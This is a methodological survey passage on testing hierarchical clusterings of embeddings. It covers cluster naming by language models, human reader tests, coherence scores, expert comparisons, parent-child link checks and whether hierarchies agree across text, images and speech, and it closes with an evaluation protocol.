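Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its AI assistant, Claude. It embeds a summary of each conversation and groups the summaries with k-means. For each group, Claude receives 50 random summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest from outside, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Naming about 1,000 groups accounted for $3.75 of the estimated $48.81 cost of processing 100,000 conversations.

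Clio builds its higher levels from the groups' names and descriptions. It embeds these, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude assigns every group to a category, then renames each category to fit the groups it received. Because Claude chooses the categories, the higher levels don't meet the strict standard of using only the embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues write that HDBSCAN and merging methods gave inferior hierarchies, but report no figures for the comparison.

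*HERCULES* (Petnehazi and Aradi, 2025) separates grouping from naming more fully. The program runs k-means on the items, then on the centres of the resulting groups, and so on up the tree. A language model names each group from a sample of its members and, above the first level, the names of its subgroups. The prompt includes no items from outside the group for contrast. In a second mode, the program clusters embeddings of the written descriptions instead of the centres. On the 20 Newsgroups collection, the adjusted Rand index averaged 0.303 with centres and 0.172 with descriptions, which is a good reason to build the whole tree before naming its groups.

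Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, replace group names with yes-or-no questions. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 groups, then split every group into about five, three times in succession, giving four levels. For each group, they showed a language model a few members and a larger number of outsiders, half of them from the three nearest groups. The model wrote ten questions per group that should get "yes" for the members and "no" for the outsiders. Removing near duplicates left 213 questions at the top level and 13,914 at the fourth.

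Oda and colleagues then assigned each question a parent. They turned the questions into statements and used a second model to estimate the probability that the specific statement implies a more general one from the group above. The general question with the highest probability became the parent. Implication has a direction, so it is at least the right kind of relation to test for.

| | Clio | HERCULES | Yes-or-no questions |
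|---|---|---|---|
| What the naming model sees | 50 members and 50 nearby outsiders | Members and, higher up, the names of subgroups | 6 to 12 members and 36 to 72 outsiders |
| What forms the higher groups | Claude, working from the names | k-means on centres or descriptions | k-means, splitting from the top |
| What the study measured | Accuracy of names, and recovery of known categories | Agreement with newsgroup labels, and how distinct the descriptions are | Performance on standard tasks, and the number of questions to read |
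| Human check of the names | Manual review | None reported | Inspection of a sample |

The last two studies make claims about interpretability with little evidence from readers. Petnehazi and Aradi computed a silhouette score on the embedded descriptions, which averaged 0.023 with centres and 0.014 with the other mode. Both values are close to zero, which indicates little separation between the groups' descriptions, and even distinct descriptions could be wrong. Oda and colleagues define "cognitive load" as the number of questions someone would have to read, which doesn't measure understanding. They acknowledge that their method needs a fuller human evaluation.

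### When a fluent name hides an incoherent group

Language models can write a plausible name for almost any set of items, for instance by making the name vague. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a question about metaphysics and a request for help with a graphics processor both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The name is accurate, but it would fit most conversations with an assistant. Haschka and Bakarji's density trees had the same problem with large groups named "engineering".

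Checking a group's name against its members doesn't reveal whether the name is too vague, because the reviewer never sees what the name should exclude. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 183 higher-level groups by hand and found that 97% of the names accurately reflected the contents, but a vague name easily passes such a review.

A better test gives a fresh reader, or a model that took no part in the naming, only the name and a mixture of unseen items. The reader decides which items belong. Oda and colleagues use a formula of this kind to filter their questions, and it works equally well for names:

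quality = share of members accepted − share of outsiders accepted

Suppose the test uses 20 members that the naming model never saw and 20 outsiders from sibling groups. With the name "birds", a reader accepts 18 members and 2 outsiders, for a quality of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. With "living things and their features", the reader accepts 19 members and 17 outsiders, for a quality of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. A name that doesn't help readers tell members from outsiders has an average quality of 0. Oda and colleagues used only five members and five outsiders per question, so each answer changes the quality by 0.2.

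A group can pass this test without forming a single category, because its name can simply list its contents. Given the name "elephants and cocktail shakers", readers could correctly assign every photograph in ReTreever's odd group of elephants and cocktail shakers. One of the five top-level groups in HERCULES is titled "Religion, Politics, and Waco Siege", which may describe its contents well without showing that they form one category. The assignment test checks the name, so the group itself needs a separate test in which readers see its members without the name.

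### Tests with human readers

Several designs have a known chance rate, which makes it possible to put their scores on a common scale:

corrected score = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 is what guessing gives, and 1 is perfect. The results in the table are invented.

| Test | What the reader does | Chance | Worked score | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder | Picks the outsider among four members and one outsider | 20% | 42 of 60 correct is 70%, or 0.63 corrected | A single group |
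| One group or two | Decides whether eight items come from one group or two | 50% | 45 of 60 correct is 75%, or 0.50 corrected | The boundary between two groups |
| Assign by name | Places an unseen item under one of four sibling names | 25% | 28 of 40 correct is 70%, or 0.60 corrected | The names of siblings |
| Name the group | Writes a name, which researchers compare with other readers' names | Measured on random groups | 60% of names share a word, against 35% for random groups, or 0.38 corrected | A single group |
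| Sort items | Puts 12 items from three groups of four into piles | Adjusted Rand index of 0 | One item in the wrong pile gives 0.74 | One level of the tree |
| Choose the parent | Places a group under one of four possible parents | 25% | 24 of 30 correct is 80%, or 0.73 corrected | A parent-child link |

Answers about the same group are not independent, so 60 answers about 12 groups are weaker evidence than 60 answers about 60 groups. It is best to average the answers for each group first and treat the groups as the sample.

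The intruder test comes from research on topic models, which describe each theme in a collection by a ranked list of words. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to topics from 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students saw the top four words of each topic and one intruder, a word that ranked low in that topic but high in another, and tried to pick out the intruder. They found 90.0% of the intruders in topics from BERTopic, the best method, and 69.3% in topics from Top2Vec, the worst. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.88 and 0.62.

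Five other students judged whether eight words came from one topic or two, using pairs of topics that were especially easy to confuse. Top2Vec did best on this task. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was 0.69 on the intruder task but only 0.27 on this harder one. Readers may therefore find each group in a tree sensible without being able to tell it apart from its siblings.

The choice of intruder also affects the score. Students found fewer intruders when the intruders were more similar to the topic's words, although the correlation was weak (−0.145). A tree is worth testing twice, once with intruders from a distant branch and once with intruders from a sibling group. If readers find the distant intruders but not the sibling ones, the split between the siblings probably means little to them.

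Tests that show people words from each group also partly measure how the program chose those words. BERTopic and Top2Vec both form their groups with HDBSCAN, but from different embeddings. BERTopic then picks words that are distinctive of a group, while Top2Vec picks words whose vectors lie near its centre. The gap between 90.0% and 69.3% could come from the groups, the embeddings or the word lists. Tests that show readers whole items, such as headlines or photographs, don't depend on how a program chooses words.

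*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to how researchers use groups of documents. Each reader saw seven documents and 15 keywords from a group and wrote a name for it. The reader then scored seven other documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted that name, and ranked them. Agreement between readers on the scores was 0.80 for groups made from Wikipedia's own categories, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For groups that three topic-modelling methods found, agreement was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of US bills.

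Each reader scored the documents against the name they had given the group, so low agreement can mean that readers had different ideas of what the group was about. Hoyle and colleagues found that groups with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. The oldest of the three methods, a version of LDA, did at least as well as the two that use embeddings.

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) was an early study that asked people what groups of neural activations contain, instead of scoring the groups only against existing labels. Dalvi and colleagues grouped the vectors that the language model BERT gives to words in context, then had annotators interpret the groups. Some matched familiar categories, such as kinds of animal, while others combined meaning with grammar or word form.

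### Random groups that people rated as coherent

Ratings are easier to collect than answers to a task, but they can mislead. Miller and Alexander (2024) tested this in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* with 38,639 short self-descriptions from Twitter users who had all recently used the word "Trump" or the name of Donald Trump's account. Miller and Alexander made ten groups with each of three methods and ten more by assigning the texts at random.

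For each group, 39 reviewers saw the top ten words and 20 sample texts. They wrote a name or answered "None", said how confident they were that the name fitted the whole group, and rated whether the words and texts belonged together. The groups from the encoder MiniLM did best on every question. The random groups did worse than LDA's but better than those from doc2vec, an older embedding method.

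But the reviewers also rated the random groups highly. Their ratings for the coherence of the top words, in particular, barely differed across the four sets of groups. Without the random groups for comparison, all the methods would have seemed to work.

Most of this collection had a political flavour, so even a random sample contained plenty of politics, and a reviewer who called it "political" was right. This is a simpler explanation than people's tendency to see patterns in noise. A coherence rating measures what a group's members have in common, even if every other item in the collection shares it too. Miller and Alexander counted the words that were unusually frequent in each group and found almost none in the random groups.

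The same confusion can occur at every level of a tree. If the tree splits a group of birds in half at random, readers will rate both halves as coherent, since each contains only birds. The random groups used for comparison should therefore come from the same parent as the real groups. If readers rate random halves of the parent as highly as its real children, the ratings do not support the split.

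Consistent names don't show that groups differ from each other. Miller and Alexander measured interpretability as the share of a group's names that contain the most common word among them, and distinctiveness as how much those names differ from the names of the most similar group. If every reviewer called all ten random groups "political", the groups would have perfect interpretability and zero distinctiveness, so judging a set of names requires both measures.

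Miller and Alexander chose not to use the intruder test because a short text can belong in several groups, which makes an intruder hard to define. For example, someone may mention both politics and family. A missed intruder therefore doesn't always mean the clustering is flawed. But if most items fit several groups equally well, a tree that gives each item one place describes them poorly, and a low intruder score is a useful warning.

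### Automatic coherence scores

Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use automatic coherence scores, which check whether a group's top words tend to occur together. Many of them build on normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −ln P(i, j)

P(i, j) is the probability that a passage contains both words. If "cat" and "dog" each occur in 2% of passages and occur together in 1%, their NPMI is ln 25 / ln 100 = 0.70. NPMI is 0 for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that always occur together. A group's score is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words.

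In the study by Prouteau and colleagues, the coherence scores ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order to the intruder scores from the students. Top2Vec had the highest coherence, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest intruder score. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the highest intruder score. This is probably partly because technical terms can regularly occur together without suggesting a theme that a reader recognises. In the Twitter study, coherence scores were almost unrelated to the reviewers' ratings, including their ratings of coherence.

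For a more direct comparison, Hoyle and colleagues ranked groups by how well readers' judgements of the documents matched the clustering method's own estimates, then checked how well other measures reproduced this ranking. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Fit" uses the scores from 1 to 5, and "rank" uses the readers' ordering of the documents.

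| Measure | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, rank | US bills, fit | US bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini as reader | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B as reader | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3-32B as reader | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| One person, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

NPMI was not useful in any column. The correlations for individual people were also low, especially for the bills, so part of the problem is that human judgements of a single group are noisy. Most of the figures have an uncertainty of 0.1 or more, which makes the differences between the three language models hard to interpret. Coherence scores may still help someone spot a group of unrelated words, but they are poor evidence that one tree is easier to understand than another.

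### Language models as stand-in judges

The same study gives the fullest evidence on whether a language model can replace a reader. Hoyle and colleagues had six models name each group and judge the documents against that name, as the people had done. They estimated the probability that a model agreed with the other readers at least as well as a randomly chosen reader did. On individual documents, this probability was 0.56 to 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and 0.22 to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, depending on the task and collection.

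A good model can therefore stand in for one reader, but it can't show whether several readers would disagree, and disagreement between people is one of the clearest signs of a poor group. Running one model many times doesn't solve this. Miller and Alexander asked ChatGPT to name each group 39 times, to match the number of human reviewers, and its names were more consistent than the reviewers' names, as one would expect when comparing one model with 39 people.

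ChatGPT also made different mistakes from the reviewers. It named a group of general self-descriptions that most reviewers had left unnamed. But it named another group by the content of the texts, while some reviewers noticed that the texts had emojis in common. A model that relies mainly on content may miss groups based on form, such as length or layout, and such groups are a common error in embedding trees.

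The evidence is weaker when a model gives ratings instead of doing a task. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo rated one topic's words at 2.8 and 3 out of 3 for relatedness, although users agreed poorly on what the topic meant. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares human and model ratings of written interpretations rather than topic words. It found a rank correlation of 0.60, which was not statistically significant with only five models (p = 0.28). The combined score also left out the judge's measures that moved in the opposite direction to the human ratings, so even 0.60 looks too favourable.

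Comparisons seem to work better. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), GPT-4.1 saw two methods' topics for the same document and chose the set that described the document better. The resulting ranking of methods agreed strongly with a human ranking. Such a ranking shows which method is better overall, but a method can win most comparisons and still produce some incoherent groups.

Most of these judges are older models, and current ones may do better. Their answers still need to be checked against people's on the material being studied, because a model that both names and judges the groups can rely on the same associations for both tasks. A sensible minimum is to use a judge from a different developer, include random groups without marking them as random, and have at least three people answer the same questions for a sample of groups.

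### Comparing groups with experts' own arrangements

All the tests so far start from groups that a method has already made. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to arrange the items themselves. In each round, an expert placed 20 statements on a flat canvas, with similar statements close together. The axes had no labels, and experts could organise each round as they liked. Six experts arranged Danish statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare, and six others arranged descriptions of how US government agencies use AI.

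The score uses triplets. For each statement, one checks which of two others the expert placed closer and whether a second expert, or an encoder, gives the same answer. Chance agreement is 50%, so the corrected score is

α = 2 × (share of triplets that agree) − 1

Experts often placed two statements in a triplet at nearly the same distance from the third, and those triplets provide little information. When one distance was at least about three times the other, α between experts reached 0.8, meaning they agreed on 90% of such triplets. Rystrøm and colleagues averaged α over a range of minimum ratios between the two distances and compared 32 encoders with the experts.

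Even the best encoder scored below the experts' agreement with each other, by 18.2 points of α for welfare, 26.9 for responsible AI and 16.1 for the US descriptions. The difference in the share of matching triplets is half as large, about 8 to 13 percentage points. That is still a large gap given how low the encoders scored. The one with the best overall result had an average α of 0.39, or agreement on about 70% of triplets.

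In one error, the encoder placed a complaint about detailed central regulation closer to a statement about social inequality than to the statement "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law". The experts had placed the complaint close to the Budget Law statement because they saw that law as a form of central regulation. The encoder apparently relied on broad topics, while the experts were sorting the statements by the cause of the problem.

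Some of the gap between encoders and experts might be unavoidable, because an encoder gives each statement a fixed position, while people can place the same statement differently depending on which others appear with it. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this by computing one fixed position per statement from all the experts' arrangements. These positions matched the experts better than any encoder did, by 13.5 to 29.9 points. They had an advantage because they were scored against the same arrangements used to compute them, but the result suggests that a fixed embedding could do considerably better than these encoders.

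The study also clustered the canvases and the embeddings using Ward's rule. On the Danish statements, the average adjusted Rand index between two experts who had arranged the same set was only 0.33. This was higher than for any encoder, though not always significantly. On the US descriptions, the experts agreed less and did not clearly beat the encoders. An index of 0.3 on specialised material can therefore be close to the agreement between experts, and 0.9 is not a reasonable expectation for a tree.

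Encoders that matched the experts better also produced groups closer to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Both measures come from the same canvases, so this is not independent confirmation. A public leaderboard's ranking of the encoders had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ranking, and the encoder that matched the experts best was only 14th on the leaderboard. The panels were small and most of the Danish experts worked at one think tank, so the experts' ranking may not hold for other readers. But the exercise took the Danish panel only half a day, so repeating it with the people who will use a tree is a practical way to choose its encoder.

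### Testing the links between parents and children

Experts' canvases show which items belong close together, but not which group should contain which. Most other tests also don't check the links between groups. Finding intruders, naming groups and rating coherence all concern one group at a time, so a tree could do well on them even if it put cats and trucks under the same parent. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) tests a little more by having a model match a set of words to the right label, with wrong labels taken from siblings where possible. This tests whether siblings are distinct, but not whether they belong under the same parent.

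Clio's test with known categories does involve choosing a parent. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad subjects. Clio grouped the conversations and named the groups without seeing the subjects. Claude then assigned each group to one of the 20 subjects. The assignments were 94% correct, compared with 5% for guessing, so the names preserved enough information to find the right subject. But the task was easier than finding good parents in real data, because people had chosen the 20 parents in advance and Claude had written the conversations, named the groups and assigned them. When Clio formed its own top level, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

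Other studies have a model judge the parent-child links directly. In *From Tags to Trees* (2026), the model answers yes if the child is a subtopic, a component or a relevant instance of the parent. This test accepts both "turtle shell" and "leatherback turtle" under "turtle", and a vague parent would pass with any child. *EvoTaxo* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 for whether each path becomes more specific and whether siblings belong together and are distinct. It reports reasonable agreement between GPT-4o mini and human ratings, but the human ratings came from only one person.

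Oda and colleagues also checked whether specific questions implied their general ones more often than the reverse. For many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions did, while the reverse was much rarer. However, the model that judged implication had also chosen the parents, picking those with the highest probability of being implied, so the figure is probably too high. In one of their examples, a question about health or medical conditions has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but an article about anxiety could get "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

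Few studies have tested the links with people, and the people who rated Wittenmayer and colleagues' feature graphs did not judge the direction of the links. A test could use the design in the last row of the earlier table, in which a reader places a group under one of four parents. The wrong parents should come from the same level of the tree as the right one, and some should be close to it.

The parent's name can give the answer away, because the naming model usually wrote it from the children's names. If a tree wrongly joins fish with trucks, the model might name the parent "fish and road vehicles", and every reader will put fish there. To prevent this, one can leave out one child, name the parent from the others, and ask readers to place the missing child. With fish left out, the model would name that parent from trucks alone, and readers would put fish somewhere else. If the remaining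 children are mammals and birds, the model might name the parent "animals", which fits fish, or "warm-blooded animals", which doesn't. As a control, one can shuffle the children among the parents and repeat the naming, which should lower the score to about 25%.

Readers may choose the right parent for a group even when the two are only associated, as shells are with turtles. Two more questions test for an is-a relation. Is everything in the child group also an example of the parent, and is everything in the parent group also an example of the child? For an is-a link, the first answer should be yes and the second no. Random guessing produces this combination a quarter of the time. It helps to repeat the questions with sample members in place of the names. A link that fails only with the names needs a better name, while one that fails both times probably doesn't belong in a hierarchy of kinds.

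## Testing whether a hierarchy carries over between text, images and speech

A tree that readers understand may still depend on the kind of data it came from. Researchers who say that a hierarchy carries over between modalities can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that one method works on text, images and speech, that the trees from each modality agree, or that a tree from one modality predicts structure in another.

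### What each claim requires

Any method that clusters vectors will run on vectors from any source, even random numbers, so running it on a new modality doesn't show that it works there. Haschka and Bakarji suggest extending their density trees to images and music because the method accepts any vectors, and Sun and colleagues call SAFARI "modality-agnostic" after running it on news and photographs. To show that a method works in each modality, one has to repeat the null-data, stability and reader tests on each kind of data.

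Showing that trees from two modalities agree requires items that exist in both, such as captioned photographs or transcribed recordings. SAFARI's news names and photographs were different items, so its two trees could not be compared leaf by leaf. The autoencoder graphs of Grandien and colleagues followed similar trends for three encoders, but all three were image encoders.

To show prediction, a tree from one modality must improve guesses about another. *HSTTA* (2026), a method for finding the image that matches a recording of brain activity (EEG), groups similar images using a Ward tree of their embeddings. With 64 groups, 63.0% of image pairs within a group shared a human category for one model and 56.0% for another, both above chance. This shows that the image tree is sensible. A test of prediction would compare searches that use this tree with searches that use a tree with shuffled leaves.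 For one of the models, the image embeddings had passed through a layer trained on other people's EEG data, so that tree was not purely visual.

An untrained encoder is another useful control. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) finds that CLIP's text embeddings become hierarchical only through training, while its image embeddings are roughly hierarchical before training starts. Some of the structure in an image tree may therefore come from raw visual similarity.

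### A tree of voices

Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, built trees from the embeddings of a network trained to recognise people by their voices. The recordings came from 40 speakers of 12 nationalities, in clips of 0.2 to 4 seconds. For each of 78 classes (the speakers, two genders, the nationalities, and 24 combinations of gender and nationality), they searched the tree for the group that matched best:

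match = clips in both the class and the group / size of the larger one

The match is the smaller of precision and recall. If a group of 100 clips contains 65 of the 80 clips in a class, the match is 0.65.

Single linkage on the 4-second clips gave the best tree. Its overall match was nearly 1 for speakers and for gender, and just above 0.6 for nationality. The first major split separated men from women, and 98% of the clips in the male group and 99% in the female group were in the correct group. HDBSCAN did worse, and its matches declined as Xu and colleagues raised the neighbour count. Single linkage probably did well because training had pulled each speaker's clips into a tight group, which left few clips in between that could chain different groups together. The comparison did not include average linkage.

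The gender result is convincing, because the root alone would score only 0.5 against a class that makes up half the clips. The nationality result is much weaker. The 40 speakers are spread over 24 combinations, an average of fewer than two each, so the perfect match for Irish men may reflect the voice of one Irish man. The search also picks the best of thousands of groups for each class, which raises the score by chance. A suitable control would shuffle nationalities among speakers of the same gender, keep each speaker's clips together, and repeat the search.

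The study shows that hierarchical clustering can recover known divisions in speech embeddings. It gives no evidence on whether speech and text share a hierarchy of meaning, because the network learned who is speaking rather than what they say. Comparing speech with transcripts would require an encoder trained on the content of speech.

### Image trees and text trees from the same models

Schwalbe and colleagues compared trees from images with trees from text in 13 vision-language models: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. They represented each class by the average embedding of its photographs, of written descriptions, or of both, and merged the classes using average linkage and cosine distance. With four collections of photographs, this gave 156 trees. They named the groups by matching the average of each group's children to embeddings of WordNet entries.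 Each entry could be used only once, so a group can end up with its second-best name.

They first classified photographs by starting at the root of each tree and choosing the nearer branch at every split. Faithfulness is the accuracy of this procedure divided by the accuracy of picking the nearest class directly. The table gives averages over models and kinds of embedding.

| Photographs | Classes | Direct accuracy | Accuracy through the tree | Faithfulness |
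|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 26% |

Longer paths probably explain much of the decline. The deepest path averaged about 6 splits for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet. If each split were right 95% of the time, a path of 6 splits would succeed 74% of the time and a path of 25 only 28%. The ImageNet tree is therefore a poor description of how the model classifies, but its individual splits may be no worse than those for CIFAR-10.

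Image trees were accompanied by more accurate classification. Mean direct accuracy was 74% with image averages and 52% with text. Most of this gap comes from the birds, where accuracy was 75.4% with images and 4.4% with text. On the other three collections, the gap was 5 to 10 percentage points. The comparison favours image averages because the items to classify were also photographs.

### What the consistency score can show

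To compare the trees with human ontologies, Schwalbe and colleagues used a score they call hierarchical consistency. For each group u, let ρ(u) be the most specific ontology entry that covers all the classes in u. For a link from u to a subgroup v, let δ be the number of steps down from ρ(u) to ρ(v). Then

link score = min(1, 1 / (0.5 δ)), or 0 if no downward path exists

consistency = average link score over all links in the tree

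One or two steps get full marks, and four steps get 0.5. This tolerance makes sense because a binary tree can't match every level of an ontology.

The printed formula can also give a bad tree a perfect score. Suppose an ontology divides things into animals (cat and dog) and vehicles (car and truck), but a tree joins cats with cars and dogs with trucks. The most specific entry covering either pair is "thing", the same as for the root, so δ is 0. The formula then divides by zero. If we treat the result as very large, the cap reduces it to 1. Going from "thing" to "cat" takes two steps, which also scores 1, so the bad tree scores as well as the correct one.

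A link also cannot easily score 0. Any entry that covers a group also covers its subgroups, so a downward path always exists if each entry has one parent. Schwalbe and colleagues give an example in which a link from "canine" to "equine" scores 0, which would make sense if the score used the groups' names instead of their classes. The bird results also suggest that the score is lenient. Text embeddings identified few of the birds, yet their trees scored between 0.82 and 0.98 on the three ontologies. Shuffling the classes among the leaves would show what score a meaningless tree gets.

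On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, text trees scored 0.015 higher than image trees on average, with a spread of 0.032 and a p-value below 0.002. In a tree of 100 classes, which has 198 links, that average difference equals about three links changing their score from 0 to 1. If the differences follow a bell curve, the image tree would fit better in about a third of comparisons. The p-value is probably too small, because the comparisons share photographs, ontologies and closely related models and so are not independent.

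The text embeddings had another advantage because the descriptions included WordNet's definitions, which can name a class's parent. WordNet defines a cat as a "feline mammal", for example. That alone could produce a difference of 0.015. The result is compatible with a small advantage for text but doesn't support the general claim that language gives a more human-like hierarchy than vision.

Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility, meaning consistency with the ontologies. Over all 156 trees, direct accuracy correlated with consistency at −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc. But these figures combine four very different collections. CIFAR-10 has high accuracy and an average SUMO consistency of about 0.81, while the bird collection has low accuracy and a consistency of about 0.98. Such differences between collections can produce a negative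 correlation even if, within each collection, more accurate models have equally plausible trees.

Across the 13 models, the published averages give correlations between a model's accuracy and the plausibility of its tree of 0.36 for SUMO, 0.47 for Yago and 0.01 for OpenCyc. Thirteen models are too few to establish a positive relation, but we see no sign that more accurate models have less plausible trees.

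The direct comparison between image and text trees used normalized edit distance, which is 0 for identical trees and 1 if one tree has to be deleted and the other built from nothing. Two random binary trees with 1,000 leaves are about 0.54 apart. The image and text trees of the same model were 0.56 to 0.65 apart, averaged over collections. On this measure, they agreed no better than random trees, even though the models had been trained to place photographs near their captions.

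Even so, the trees may agree on many groups. Edit distance also counts differences in shape, so two lopsided trees can be far apart even if both keep the birds together. The random level depends on tree size, falling to about 0.35 for very small trees. A better control would keep the shapes of both trees and shuffle the classes among the leaves of one.

### The hypothesis that models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and modalities are converging on one representation of reality. A photograph and its caption come from the same scene, so a model that learns enough about either should learn about the scene. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, and that larger models are more likely to find the same good solution. They acknowledge that convergence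 is limited because different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

To test this, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the k images nearest to its image and the k captions nearest to its caption, then counted the pairs that appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |image neighbours of i ∩ caption neighbours of i| / k

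A photograph and its caption score 0.3 if three of the photograph's ten nearest photographs have captions among the caption's ten nearest captions. The vision and language models can have different numbers of dimensions, because the measure only compares lists of neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that better language models overlapped more with vision models, and took this as evidence of convergence.

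### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise similarity scores between models. Some global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. CKA can be high for unrelated data when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which can raise the best score by chance.

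Their correction shuffles the captions among the images and recomputes the score many times. Each shuffle applies to every layer, and the program again takes the best pair of layers, so the null scores benefit from the same search. If s is the real score, t is the 95th percentile of the scores, and the maximum possible score is 1, then

corrected score = max(0, (s − t) / (1 − t))

For neighbour overlap, shuffled pairs score k/(n − 1) on average before any search over layers. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 items, this is about 0.01, so the correction changes little.

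Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the global CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The evidence for growing global similarity therefore largely disappears after the correction. The models still increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but no longer on how far apart those neighbours are.

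These correlations describe a trend across models, not how much the models agree. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) gives a better idea of that. On the Wikipedia data, the best neighbourhood overlap between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, while pairs of models from the same modality reached about 0.5. With clean captions that described the images well, the overlap between modalities rose above 0.3, which was higher than the overlap between CLIP's own image and text embeddings. Training a shared space therefore doesn't guarantee matching neighbourhoods.

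### Upper and lower levels of the tree

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection, which can be a broad group, so overlap among them does not establish that two modalities share only the lower branches of a tree. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With the neighbourhood kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Pairs of models from the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not simply an effect of having more items.

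In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may have the same neighbours because there are few other cars. In a larger one, the nearest photograph may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they group different items at the bottom of the tree. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for captioned video and audio in collections of up to 100,000 items, although the audio test did not cover the meaning of speech.

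They also compared distances among ImageNet photographs with distances among long captions. For class averages, the rank correlation between images and captions was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Over all photographs, the correlation between images and captions was only 51–58% of that between vision models. Within classes it was 77–85%, so detailed structure was partly shared too. Lengthening the captions to about 100 to 250 words narrowed the gap, but longer captions did not close it.

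*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing trees. It computed a minimum spanning tree for each modality and counted the links that appear in both. The links in a minimum spanning tree determine every merge in single-linkage clustering. For all 204 pairs of models, the overlap was significantly higher than for shuffled pairs, which You and colleagues take as evidence that global structure also converges.

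The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the upper levels of a tree. The minimum spanning tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and in random data these make up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the tree's links. The measure therefore depends heavily on local structure, which is consistent with its correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. The top ten splits of a single-linkage tree of 1,024 items depend on only the ten longest of its 1,023 links, so two trees could share many links and still have different top branches.

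You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length received about 39% of full credit, the overlap kept 35% of its value. With a tolerance ten times stricter, it kept 5.5%. The lengths are therefore somewhat related, but they don't match closely enough to treat merge heights as interchangeable.

The evidence best supports expecting text and image hierarchies to share some broad groups, though their closest pairs of leaves often differ in a large collection. Exact merge heights are unlikely to carry over. Whether the few merges near the root agree is unknown, because none of these measures tests them separately. A level should also be defined by the share of the collection in each group, because ten items can form a broad group in a small collection but be near duplicates in a large one.

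### A protocol for paired data

The following procedure tests whether two trees agree and at which levels:

1. Collect at least several hundred pairs, such as photographs with captions that describe them or recordings with transcripts. Remove near duplicates in either modality, and keep one caption per photograph.
2. Choose an encoder for each modality. To test whether separately trained models agree, avoid encoders such as CLIP that learned from matched pairs.
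3. Build each tree separately, and fix all settings before comparing them. Don't cluster images and captions together, because vision-language models often place them in different regions and the first split may only separate the modalities.
4. Match the leaves by pair, and delete any leaf without a partner from both trees.
5. Cut both trees into the same numbers of groups, for example 5, 20 and 100, and compute the adjusted Rand index at each level. Also measure triplet agreement within branches of different sizes.
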